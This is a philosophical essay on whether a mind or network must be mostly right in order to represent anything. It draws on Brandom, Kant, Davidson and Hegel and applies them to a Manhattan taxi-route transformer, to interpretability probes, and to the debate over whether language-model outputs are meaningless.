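# Must a mind be mostly right in order to represent anything? The argument from representational purport and its bearing on artificial systems

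## What it means for a state to represent, and to misrepresent

Beliefs, perceptions, sentences and maps all represent the world as being a certain way, and they misrepresent it when it is not that way. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about how much error is compatible with representing anything at all. On one view, a creature whose states were mostly false would have no beliefs, because nothing would make its states about the world in the first place. The philosopher Robert Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, traces this idea to Immanuel Kant and finds it again in the twentieth-century philosopher Donald Davidson. On the opposing view, a creature or a machine can represent a great deal and get most of it wrong.

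An experiment with taxi routes illustrates the disagreement. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote out journeys through Manhattan as strings of compass directions and trained neural networks to predict each next turn, without ever showing them a map. One network, trained on 91 million random drives, proposed a legal turn almost every time. To find the street plan its routes implied, the researchers had it generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places and drew a map that would allow those routes, adding nonexistent streets only when a route required them. The map looked little like Manhattan. Streets labeled northwest ran east, and some streets could exist only as flyovers above others.

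Suppose that this drawing copied thousands of states inside the network, each presenting a street as running from one corner to another, and most of them false. (*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the real network's internals and found a highly accurate map.) The imagined network might represent Manhattan badly, or it might not represent Manhattan at all. "Badly" seems the natural answer, since the states came from Manhattan routes and the network uses them to navigate. But if hardly any of the supposed streets match, we can ask what makes this a bad map of Manhattan rather than a bad map of Boston, or a tangle of numbers that an observer has chosen to draw as streets.

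### Content, purport and success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. The term has little to do with intending to act. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that this relation is odd because its object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but someone can admire Sherlock Holmes even though Holmes doesn't. Intentionality matters to the question about error because a state that has it can be right or wrong about what it concerns.

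A state's content is what the world would have to be like for the state to be right. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, define contents as satisfaction conditions and distinguish them from the vehicle, which is the physical state that does the representing, and the target, which is the thing represented. In the taxi network, the vehicle would be a pattern of activity, the target a corner in Manhattan, and the content something like "a street leads northwest from here". The same pattern could be false with this content and true with a different one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than heat.

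Brandom distinguishes representational purport from representational success. A state has purport if it presents things as being a certain way, and it has success if they are that way. Misrepresentation is purport without success, and it is common in ordinary life. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a bus stop for the bus to her university, which usually comes at 9:05. The stop has no timetable, and the company canceled the service the day before. Her belief that the bus will come has a definite content, which is false. The belief also explains why she is waiting, and shows that she is misinformed rather than irrational. Their other example, a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away, suggests that false contents do not require language.

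### A wrong map and a stain

Misrepresenting differs from not representing. Suppose a coffee stain on a tablecloth has roughly the shape of Manhattan. A surveyor's map with the same outline would be wrong wherever it departed from the shoreline, but the stain isn't wrong anywhere, and it wouldn't be accurate even if its edge happened to follow the shoreline exactly. Since the stain and the map have the same shape and match the world equally well, the difference between having a false content and having none must come from something else, such as the thing's purpose, history or use. Theories of content disagree about what that is.

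Sentences show the same contrast. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare "all birds fly", which is false, with "all blergs floop", which is neither true nor false because it has no meaning.

If a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it reliably correlates with, then it cannot misrepresent. Baker and colleagues, who survey how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", treat this as the least demanding notion in use and explain why it leaves no room for mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes will at first reach left for objects on the right, and the obvious explanation is that the visual system has misplaced them. But the flipped image correlates with the scene as tightly as the normal one did, so the internal states carry just as much information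 as before, and correlation alone gives no reason to call them wrong.

Correlation alone cannot explain error, as their other example shows. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain region responds in the same way to faces and to face-like outlets. Judged by correlation, the region accurately signals "face or face-like outlet" and never errs. To call its response to the outlet a mistake, we need a reason to say that it is supposed to detect only faces, such as its owner's need to find other people. If representing were only correlating, we couldn't ask whether the taxi network has a bad map, because its states would be right about whatever they correlated with.

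### Entertaining and endorsing

One can have a content in mind without taking it to be true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a proposition, such as that it is raining, from the attitudes one can take to it. A person can believe that it is raining, want it to rain, or suppose that it is raining to work out whether the match would go ahead. Someone who only supposes that it is raining entertains the content without the endorsement that belief involves.

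The two acts can share a single content. Brandom supports this with a point about "if" from the logician Gottlob Frege. A person who asserts "if it is raining, the match is off" has not asserted that it is raining. The person may then add "it is raining" and conclude that the match is off. This reasoning is valid only if "it is raining" means the same in both sentences. So the content must be separable from the act of asserting it.

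Whether a system's states are largely correct depends only on the contents it endorses. A traveler who wonders whether the bus comes at 9:05, 9:10 or 9:15 has at least two false contents in mind but has made no mistake. An unfulfilled wish is not an error either. Counting every content a mind can entertain would also make the measure useless, because anyone who can entertain a content can ordinarily entertain its denial, and one of the two is true. About half the contents would then be true for experts and novices alike.

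Endorsement need not take the form of a sentence. Chalmers allows that a mouse with a map-like representation of places endorses a spatial structure, which can be true or false of its surroundings, and an internal street plan could qualify in the same way. With animals and machines, it is hard to find out which contents they endorse. Neuroscientists interpret some activity in a mouse's place cells (neurons that normally signal where the animal is) as imagined paths through a maze it has not yet explored. An observer who took that activity to be the mouse's estimate of its present position would wrongly conclude that the mouse was badly mistaken about where it was. Chalmers raises a similar worry about AI systems. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either one could be a goal, a belief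 or a supposition.

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind could entertain contents without endorsing any of them. Brandom's argument from representing to being right starts from the claim that it could not.

### How much error is allowed

People who say that representation requires accuracy, or requires the possibility of error, may have any of three claims in mind:

- *The possible-error claim*: a state represents only if it could be wrong.
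- *The some-correct claim*: a system represents only if some of what it endorses is correct.
- *The mostly-correct claim*: a system represents only if most of what it endorses is correct.

Many philosophers accept the possible-error claim. The encyclopedia entry on teleological theories puts it as a slogan: "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing". The claim excludes the coffee stain, which cannot be wrong, but it sets no minimum on accuracy. The imagined taxi network meets it because most of the network's states are wrong. The some-correct claim requires a little more. A network that had Broadway right and every other street wrong would meet it, and so would a person with one true belief in a thousand. Under the mostly-correct claim, that person would need more than five hundred true beliefs, if beliefs can be counted, and the imagined network would not have even a bad map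 of Manhattan.

All three are claims about what representing is. The mostly-correct claim is that a believer cannot be mostly wrong. This differs from the observation that animals and people tend to get things right, which might be true because those that got things wrong died young.

The claim that many representings must be true is easily confused with the claim that most must be. Brandom, setting out the Kantian idea, first writes that "some, indeed, many" representings must be true, and a little later that "many, perhaps most" of the endorsed ones must be. He is sketching a program there and leaves open whether it can succeed, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to answer a skeptic, since a skeptic can concede a handful of truths and still doubt nearly everything else. The possible-error claim does not refute the mostly-correct one. Each of a person's beliefs might be capable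 of being false even if most of them could not be false together, just as each ticket in a raffle may lose even though one of them must win.

Alice's case suggests why someone might hold the mostly-correct claim. Anyone who says she is wrong about the bus assumes she is right about many other things, such as where the stop is, what buses do, and which university she attends. Davidson argues that this holds for believers in general.

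### Language models and probes

The question now has practical importance because engineers build systems whose internal states look like candidates for representing. The best known are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that did come next in the training text receive higher probabilities. This stage rewards good prediction whether or not the text is true, and developers usually train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The taxi network has the same design, known as a transformer, but uses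 compass directions instead of words. It has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, and each layer produces 1,600 numbers per token.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They record the activations *h* that many inputs produce, label each input with the right answer, and fit weights *W* and *b* so that ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*) gives that answer, where g converts the raw score into a prediction. Then they test the probe on new inputs. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where a probe could tell from the activations whether a black tile lay on a given square. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high accuracy shows only that the information is there to be read. The network may never use it, and a sufficiently complicated probe may be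 computing the answer itself. To guard against the second problem, researchers train another probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. To test whether the network uses the information, they alter the activations and watch the output. When researchers changed the Othello network's activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4", it made moves that suited a white tile.

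Methods of this kind overturned the first verdict on the taxi network. Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6 percent of Manhattan's intersections from its activations, each with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the network's encoded position to place the taxi at a corner next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the corners they could test, the network responded in at least one trial with the turn that would reach the destination from there. The network made illegal turns because, on long rides that were still far from their goal, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened and signals for other corners interfered with it. Vafa and colleagues had tried to rule out a good map with occasional errors. They added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and got a far more recognizable plan of the city. But that control covers only random errors,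 and the network's errors were concentrated in particular conditions, so its bad routes were poor evidence that its map was bad.

A probe's score would not distinguish the imagined network, whose map of Manhattan is mostly false, from a network with no map. As Chalmers notes, researchers need to know the facts to train a probe, and the probe is then trained to find states that line up with those facts. A probe trained on Manhattan's real streets would do equally badly on both networks. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a low score that a network does not encode something. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would already need some view about what gives a state its content, and on some views content depends partly on accuracy.

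This leaves open whether the mostly-correct claim is true and what it would imply for machines if it were. If a system must be mostly right to represent anything, an engineer who tests a system and finds it mostly wrong could infer that it has no beliefs. Another engineer, convinced on separate grounds that the system has beliefs, could infer that most of them are true and start to rely on it.

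## Doubting that thoughts are true and doubting that they have content

An engineer who calls a system mostly wrong assumes that the system's states have content, since a state without content can't be wrong. Whether they do have content is a separate question. Brandom credits Kant with distinguishing it from the question of whether they are true, and explains the difference by contrasting Kant with Descartes.

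Descartes distinguished minds from bodies by how we know them. He held that we can be ignorant of or mistaken about anything in the physical world, but that we know our own thoughts simply by having them. He took it for granted that thoughts are by nature about things, and asked whether things are as our thoughts present them and how we could show it. The doubt he tried to answer is epistemological skepticism, which grants that our representations have content but questions whether they are true or justified.

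Kant asked about a relation that Descartes had taken for granted, the one between a representation in us and its object. In a letter to his former student Marcus Herz from the early 1770s, quoted in Stevenson's *Objects of Representation*, he asked what grounds this relation. The corresponding doubt is semantic skepticism, the view that it makes no sense to say that a mental state purports to show how things are. A semantic skeptic claims that nothing in a person is the kind of thing a stove's temperature could make true or false, which is different from claiming that the person's belief that the stove is hot might be false.

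Kant's question comes first because nobody can explain what it is for a belief to be true without some idea of what it is to believe something. The epistemological skeptic also needs an answer to it, because suggesting that all of a man's beliefs about the street outside are false requires crediting him with beliefs about the street. The same state therefore cannot be both false and without content.

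An answer to the doubt about truth can also fail because of what it assumes about content. Traditional empiricists founded knowledge on basic reports, such as "this is red", which they thought a person could make without knowing anything else. Brandom endorses the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's objection to this view. A report can be evidence for a further claim only if it has content, and Sellars argued that reports get their content from a practice in which people also reach claims by inference. Someone who could only report, and never infer, would be like a parrot that has learned to squawk at red things. Even if its squawks were perfectly reliable, the parrot couldn't use them as premises.

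None of this answers the epistemological skeptic. A detective has to understand a witness's statement before checking it, but can understand it without knowing whether it is true. Similarly, an account of what makes a belief a belief about the street could leave open whether the belief is true. Kant thought the right account would not leave this open, and he argued for something of the kind in his "Refutation of Idealism". But this goes much further than saying that the question of content comes before the question of truth. One can accept that order and still hold that the correct theory of content allows a mind to be wrong about nearly everything.

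### How a theory of content can make skepticism unavoidable

A theory of content can also decide the matter in the skeptic's favor. In *Knowing and Representing*, Brandom (2011) finds an argument for this in the Introduction to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. He draws from it two requirements on any theory of knowledge, including its underlying theory of content. Under the Genuine Knowledge Condition, the theory must leave it intelligible that, when all goes well, things are as they appear to us. Under the Intelligibility of Error Condition, it must also make sense of our being wrong about how things are.

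Both conditions concern what is possible, so a theory could meet them even if people in fact knew very little. A theory on which representing is only correlating, for instance, fails the condition on error because it leaves no room for mistakes. How a theory could fail the condition on knowledge takes longer to explain, and Brandom starts from the history of the idea of representation.

Earlier philosophers explained appearance by resemblance, as a portrait is accurate to the extent that it shares the sitter's colors and shapes. Copernicus made this hard to maintain, because the appearance of a still Earth with the Sun moving around it doesn't resemble the reality of a spinning Earth and a still Sun. Descartes found a better model in his own mathematics. The equation x² + y² = d looks nothing like a circle, and ax + by = c looks nothing like a line, yet solving the two together gives the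 points where the line and the circle meet. The equations represent the figures because the whole system of equations corresponds to the system of figures, so that permitted steps with the symbols match possible constructions in geometry.

Descartes also argued that if we could know things only by representing them, we would have to represent our representations in order to know those, and so on in an endless regress. He concluded that the mind grasps some of its representations directly and knows other things only through them. Brandom thinks this two-stage picture leads to skepticism only if we add that thoughts have a conceptual structure, which makes them intelligible, while the things they represent have none. Hegel attributed a view of this kind to Kant, quite unfairly in Brandom's opinion.

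Suppose the addition is correct. If we can understand the relation between a thought and the thing it represents only by representing that relation, we then have to understand how the new representation relates to its object, and so on without end. We never find out what representing is, and the result is semantic skepticism. If instead we grasp the relation directly, then to understand the thought is already to understand it as answerable to the thing. Brandom takes this to mean that the thing must be able to give us reasons for judging the thought right or wrong, as the wetness of the street can be a reason to reject the thought that the street is dry. But he also holds that only something with conceptual structure can be a reason, and on the view in question things have no such structure. Nobody could then make sense of a thought's getting a thing right, so semantic skepticism would follow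 without any appeal to dreams or deceiving demons.

According to Brandom, Hegel solves this by defining the conceptual so that it covers facts as well as thoughts. Something has conceptual structure if it excludes some things and has others as consequences. A piece of metal cannot be both pure copper and an electrical insulator, even if nobody had ever thought about metals. A person can believe that the same piece is both, but ought to give up one of those beliefs.

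The argument depends most on the premise that represented things must be able to supply reasons. Brandom says so, and concedes that Hegel doesn't argue for the premise in the Introduction. Philosophers who explain content by causes have little reason to accept it. They can say that a mouse's map of a maze is about the maze because of how the maze shaped it, whether or not mazes give mice reasons. So the argument counts only against theories that combine the demand for reasons with a world that cannot supply any. The two conditions don't depend on that premise, so other theories of content can be required to meet them too.

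Avoiding skepticism in this way doesn't answer Kant's question of what representational purport is. In the second lecture of the same work, Brandom finds an answer in Hegel's description of how people discover mistakes. A woman sees a stick half under water and believes that it is bent. She pulls it out and believes that it is straight. Since she also believes that the stick is rigid and kept its shape, she has to give up one of these beliefs. By treating them as in conflict, she treats them as beliefs about one stick, because one stick's being bent doesn't conflict with another's being straight. When she drops the belief that the stick was bent, she treats that belief as recording only how the stick looked. She doesn't need the concepts of appearance and reality to do this. Her response to the conflict shows that she takes the stick to determine whether her beliefs are correct.

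She could do all of this and be wrong both times. If the stick were slightly curved, she might first think it was sharply bent and then think it was perfectly straight. It is harder to say whether she could do this if almost all her beliefs were false, including those about rigidity, water and her own eyesight.

According to Redding's *An Hegelian Solution to a Tangle of Problems Facing Brandom's Analytic Pragmatism*, Michael Kremer objects that Brandom has no adequate account of representational success and therefore none of representational purport. Redding illustrates the difficulty with the thylacine, a Tasmanian marsupial that is probably extinct. People who disagree about whether any survive can argue over droppings and revise conflicting beliefs, but seeing a thylacine would be a very different kind of evidence. If content consists only in how beliefs bear on one another, it is hard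 to see why the animal itself should make any difference.

Kremer's objection links purporting to represent something to representing it correctly, but the link is too loose to answer the skeptic. Perhaps nobody can explain what it is for a belief to be about thylacines without explaining what it would be to get thylacines right. It doesn't follow that anyone has got them right. Everyone who believes that thylacines survive may be mistaken, and their beliefs would still be about thylacines.

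### Knowing which content a state has

A person can be sure that something has a content without knowing what the content is. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye 2025) describes a woman, Sita, who overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window but can't tell whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. When somebody asks her about it later, she answers, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." She is passing on whatever the speaker meant, so her report has a definite content, but she plausibly doesn't know what that content is.

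Sita could ask the speaker what he meant, but she would have to look at the window to find out whether he was right. If the voice she thought she heard was really a creaking hinge, nobody said anything, so there is nothing whose meaning or truth she could find out. Her doubt about which bat he meant is neither epistemological nor semantic skepticism.

Descartes left no room for this doubt about one's own thoughts, since he held that we know them by having them. The doubt often arises about other people, animals and machines. It is easy to mistake for semantic skepticism because both can start from the observation that several interpretations fit the evidence. That observation shows only that we don't know which interpretation is correct. The conclusion that there is no content requires the further premise that nothing else determines which is correct. In Sita's case that premise is false,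 because the speaker's intention determines it.

### Meaningless, false or hard to read

Current disputes about machines involve all three doubts. Some philosophers argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless, which is semantic skepticism confined to one kind of text. Users complain that chatbots state falsehoods. Researchers who study a network's activations usually assume that a pattern stands for something and try to find out what, as in Chalmers's example of a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active.

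The first of two premises in Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument for meaninglessness is that a sentence means something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a shape in the window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a bat used in sports. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and something has to settle which conventions apply. The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to use the word.

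Their second premise is that language models have no such intentions. Engineers train the models to predict tokens, which often don't correspond to meaningful units of language. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket.

The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because although the code is the same when the word enters the network, each later layer computes a token's activations partly from those of the tokens before it. "Bat" therefore has different activations in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on the code. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same parameters and produce the same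 outputs, so nothing inside it would make our meanings a better fit than theirs.

This thought experiment counts only against theories that make content depend entirely on what is inside the system. Content externalists hold that content depends partly on the system's surroundings and history, which would differ for the two models because they learned from different communities. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have defended language models on externalist grounds. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who borrows a word must intend to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

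That reply brings back a regress much like the one that worried Descartes. If marks get their meaning from intentions, and intentions also have content, then something other than a further intention must give intentions their content. Hattangadi and Schoubye suggest that, for speakers' unconscious beliefs about their words, this might be internal units that correspond to the items in some domain and vary with their properties. Researchers would have to test whether a language model has such units for the meanings of words, and a description of its training doesn't settle the matter. The taxi network was trained only to predict turns, but researchers could still identify nearly every intersection in Manhattan from its activations.

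Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They hold that existing theories of human language already apply to chatbots, whose outputs can be meaningful without any intentions or other mental states behind them. In support, they point out that even people's words can differ from what they have in mind. Someone who says "the station is on the left" while meaning that it is on the right has said something false, although the thought was true. Here the speaker's intention does not override the words, as Sita's overrode the obvious reading of hers in the case of the bat. One could accept both verdicts by holding that a speaker's intention determines which of the meanings available in the language her words have, but the slip does suggest that a sentence can mean something its speaker never intended to convey.

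### What it takes for an output to be false

Suppose a chatbot's biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano includes the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". He taught in Turin, so most readers who know this will call the sentence false. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that if "Peano" in the output refers to nobody, we can't call this sentence false or the accurate sentences around it true. A sentence is false only if it has content and the world doesn't match that content. Anyone who calls the output false therefore can't consistently call it meaningless.

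If a chatbot says falsely that Peano taught in Bologna, it doesn't follow that the chatbot believes this, or that it represents Peano at all. A misprinted train timetable is false too, but it has no beliefs, and its content comes from the people who publish and use it. Likewise, a false output must have content, but this leaves open whether the system that produced it has any content of its own.

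Hattangadi and Schoubye can restate the complaint without the contradiction. They describe hallucinations, the falsehoods that a language model produces, as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and they hold that readers supply the interpretation. Suppose that an ant crawling in the sand leaves a trail that happens to look like the sentence about the bat. Sita may read the trail as English, in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote it, yet agree when pressed that it has no meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye call what she supplies "ersatz meaning", and think that readers of chatbots do the same. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to refer to the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false.

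On this view, calling an output false means that it is false as readers naturally take it. This makes the complaint consistent, but Baggio and Murphy worry that such a view makes an output's truth depend on its readers and leaves no standard for choosing among competing interpretations. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. If a chatbot produces the sentence and a British and a Canadian reader disagree about whether it is true, neither has misread it, because it has no correct reading. Baggio and Murphy don't escape the difficulty entirely, since they too deny that language models can refer. They tentatively suggest that the characters a model simulates could count as members of our linguistic community.

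Hattangadi and Schoubye recommend that readers choose the interpretation from which they can expect the greatest benefit, such as true beliefs or knowledge. But a reader who knew where Peano taught could then take "Bologna" to mean Turin, and the sentence would contain no error. Nobody reads biographies that way, because we take "Bologna" to mean what it means in English. Hattangadi and Schoubye could answer that the pretense covers the whole language, so that a reader who treats the output as English has to accept the English meanings of its words. This improves their view, but it makes the content depend on a shared practice, so an individual reader can misread the output.

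The difference is clearer when nobody reads the output. Suppose a language model fills in the dose on a hospital patient's record, and a pump acts on the number before anyone sees it. If the number is ten times too high, the entry was wrong as soon as the model produced it, even though nobody had interpreted it. The record's designers had decided that this field gives a dose in milligrams, and their decision is enough to make the entry wrong. People still supply the content, but through a convention that was already in place. Hattangadi and Schoubye similarly accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, because the copier preserves the meaning of what Carson wrote. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way, but a convention about what a field contains doesn't require the model to preserve anything.

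If human conventions can give outputs their content, a model's false outputs are no evidence that the model itself represents anything. This explanation is much less plausible for internal states, because no convention assigns meanings to patterns of activation, and the patterns have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. The taxi network made illegal turns when the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and it did so before any researcher had trained a probe on it. A semantic skeptic about machines can describe those causes without saying that the network represented anything. But anyone who says the network had the taxi's position wrong needs to explain what made its state about a place in Manhattan, and cannot do so by appealing only to human readers.

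## The two-step argument from representing to being mostly right

One possible explanation is that a system's states are about Manhattan only because the system has much of Manhattan right. Brandom (2006), in *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, describes a general argument that would support explanations of this kind. He thinks that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam has revived it, as Davidson has, and he divides it into two steps. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

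1. A mind has at least one state that purports to represent something.
2. *Step one:* a mind can entertain a content only if it endorses some other contents.
3. *Step two:* a mind can entertain some contents and endorse others only if many, perhaps most, of those it endorses are correct.
4. Therefore many, perhaps most, of the contents that this mind endorses are correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemological skeptics already grant that our states have content. But Brandom, who calls Kant's idea "exceptionally bold", aims to set out what someone would have to prove to refute the skeptic with a theory of content. He doesn't claim that the argument succeeds.

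Step one rules out a mind that considers how things might be but has no beliefs about how they are. Skeptics rarely rely on this possibility, since they usually grant that people have beliefs and ask whether those beliefs are true. The imagined taxi network doesn't raise this possibility either, because it presents thousands of streets as real. In both cases, the dispute is over step two.

Even a sound version of the argument would show only that most of a mind's beliefs are true. Brandom also hopes for grounds to reject skepticism about justification, but a person could hold mostly true beliefs for bad reasons. Davidson conceded this about his own argument, as Pritchard (2013) notes in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*.

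### Judgment first or content first

Philosophers before Kant usually explained thinking by starting with ideas. On their account, a woman joins her ideas of a coin and of copper in the judgment that the coin is copper, then combines her judgments in reasoning. According to Brandom, Kant started with judgments instead, because he took a judgment to be the smallest thing for which a thinker can be responsible. Nobody can criticize the woman for merely having an idea of copper, but once she judges that the coin is copper, she has committed herself to its melting at 1084°C. On this view, to have the concept of copper is to be able to use it in judgments like these.

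This makes content depend on the ability to judge, which is not enough to establish step one. Someone who knows the rules of chess can decline to play, and perhaps someone able to judge could decline to judge anything. Step one requires a reason why entertaining one content involves actually endorsing others.

Brandom takes a reason from Frege, who, on his reading, held that entertaining the thought that the coin is copper consists in endorsing various conditionals that contain it. Some give consequences of the thought, such as "if the coin is copper, it conducts electricity." Others give conditions under which it would be true, such as "if the coin melts at exactly 1084°C, it is copper." So a person who only wonders whether the coin is copper is already committed to claims about how copper behaves.

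But this helps the anti-skeptic very little. The woman could endorse thousands of such conditionals without believing that there are any coins, whereas Brandom's version of step one requires her to take some things to actually be one way or another. And if some of the conditionals are true just because of what the words mean, being right about them doesn't show that she is right about what the world is like, just as someone can know that bachelors are unmarried without knowing whether any particular man is a bachelor.

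A better reason comes from the account of purport that Brandom finds in Hegel. On this account, the woman with the stick treats her beliefs as being about one thing by treating them as in conflict. If she merely entertained their contents, they would not conflict, since anyone can wonder both whether a stick is bent and whether it is straight. So a mind that never endorsed anything would have no conflicts to settle, and on this account its states would not purport to be about anything. This supports step one only for those who accept the account.

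Frege observed that "it is raining" can occur unasserted after "if". This shows that any one content can be represented without being endorsed, but not that all of a mind's contents could go unendorsed at once, so it doesn't count against step one. Similarly, any person at a dinner might have been a guest, but it doesn't follow that everybody could have been, because someone had to host.

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who explain content through information and causes, work in the opposite order. Brandom calls theirs a "layer-cake picture". They first explain how states get their contents, independently of what the creature takes to be true. They then explain what puts some of those states "in the belief box", a metaphor for the role a state plays when the creature accepts it as true. This approach doesn't rule out a creature with many contentful states and an empty belief box, though such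 a creature would be strange and probably wouldn't survive long.

Brandom says he is not arguing for one approach over the other. Elsewhere, he doubts that anyone can find decisive arguments about rival orders of explanation in semantics at such a level of abstraction. Step one is therefore open to reasonable dispute. But rejecting it does little to help a skeptic about human knowledge, since people have many beliefs.

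Step one also doesn't specify how many other contents a mind must endorse, only that it must endorse "some". A mind that endorsed three contents and had two of them right would be mostly right, and no skeptic would mind conceding that. Brandom calls the thought behind step one Quinean, after the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose own view would require a larger number. *Some Hegelian Ideas of Note* describes Quine as taking the smallest unit of meaning to be everything a person believes, together with the inferential links between those beliefs. On that view a person can't have one content without endorsing a great many others, though how many of those have to be true is a separate question.

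### How much truth Kant's Refutation delivers

Step two addresses that further question. Davidson defends this step by considering what an interpreter must assume, and Putnam by considering what it takes to refer to things. It descends from a proof that Kant added to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. That proof directly targets a doubt of Descartes's, even if skepticism played only a minor part in Kant's project, as *Brandoms Kantische Lehren*, a critical essay in German, contends.

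Kant, in *Refutation of Idealism*, attributes to Descartes the position that "I am" is the only claim about existence that we cannot doubt, and that nobody can prove from immediate experience that anything exists outside them. He tries to show that the inner experience Descartes never doubted depends on outer experience. Suppose a man is aware that he felt pleased and then felt pain. Kant's reasoning applies to him as follows:

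- The man is aware of his own existence as ordered in time.
- He can order his states in time only by relating them to something he perceives that persists while they change.
- What persists cannot be one of his own representations. They come and go as well, so he would need something distinct from them in order to date them.
- He must therefore perceive an actual thing outside him, and having a representation of such a thing is not enough.

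If this is right, the man's awareness of his own states in time is also an awareness of things in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* adds a reason from David Hume why the man's self can't be what persists: people find no permanent self when they look inward.

In a note to the proof, Kant allows that any given representation of an outer thing may be a product of the imagination, as in dreams and delusions, though he thinks the imagination can only rework earlier perceptions of real things. He says he had to prove only that "inner experience in general is possible only through outer experience in general". To find out whether a particular experience is genuine, we have to check its details and how well it coheres with the rest of our experience.

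Kant's German for "in general" is *überhaupt*, which in this sentence means something closer to "at all" or "as such", although the English can sound like "for the most part". The proof requires some genuine outer experience but doesn't limit what share of experiences can be dreams. The encyclopedia's reconstruction ends with "generally veridical experiences", which is stronger than Kant's claim in the note.

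Even a genuine perception can come with a great deal of error. Kant's example of how we measure time is the motion of the sun relative to objects on the earth. For centuries people ordered their days by this motion while being wrong about which body was moving, how far away the sun was and what it was made of. But they did perceive lasting things outside them, which is all the proof requires.

Kant's longer argument about objects, the Transcendental Deduction, doesn't obviously supply more. There he holds that our representations of objects are objectively valid, meaning that they represent features of reality that don't depend on how anyone perceives them. A skeptic would want a reason to believe this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments*, Kant appears at this point simply to assume that the representations that make up experience are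 objectively valid.

### From some to many to most

The Refutation therefore supports the some-correct claim, if it works at all. Brandom presents it as supporting a stronger claim, but the steps from "some" to "many" and from "many" to "most" each need their own argument. For example, a person with ten thousand beliefs, a thousand of them true, has many true beliefs even though most of their beliefs are false.

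Quine's view about meaning doesn't justify the move from "some" to "many". It implies that a person whose mind has any content endorses many other contents, but very few of those might be true.

Brandom supports the step to "most" with the thought that we can't make sense of being wrong in special cases unless we are largely right. But suppose a new postman knows where a street is, that it has two hundred houses, and that each house has a number and one family in it. He has mixed up his lists, so he assigns the wrong family to every house. His few true beliefs are enough to make all two hundred mistakes intelligible. So even if every error requires a background of truth, the same small background can support many errors, and the requirement doesn't show that truths outnumber errors.

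A defender of step two can fairly reply that the postman, like Alice at her bus stop, is also right about many things too obvious to mention. But whether these make him mostly right depends on how we count beliefs, and Brandom gives no method for counting them.

### Stroud's objection

Kant's proof and the two-step argument are both transcendental arguments. In such an argument, a philosopher starts from something about our minds that the skeptic grants, and claims that something the skeptic doubts is a necessary condition for it. In 1968 Barry Stroud, discussing arguments about what makes language possible, raised an objection that made many philosophers give up on transcendental arguments as proofs about the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, a skeptic can always insist that it is enough for us to believe that the condition holds, or for it to look "for all the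 world" as if it did. Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, calls this the substitution objection, because wherever a philosopher claims that *p* is required, the skeptic substitutes the belief that *p*.

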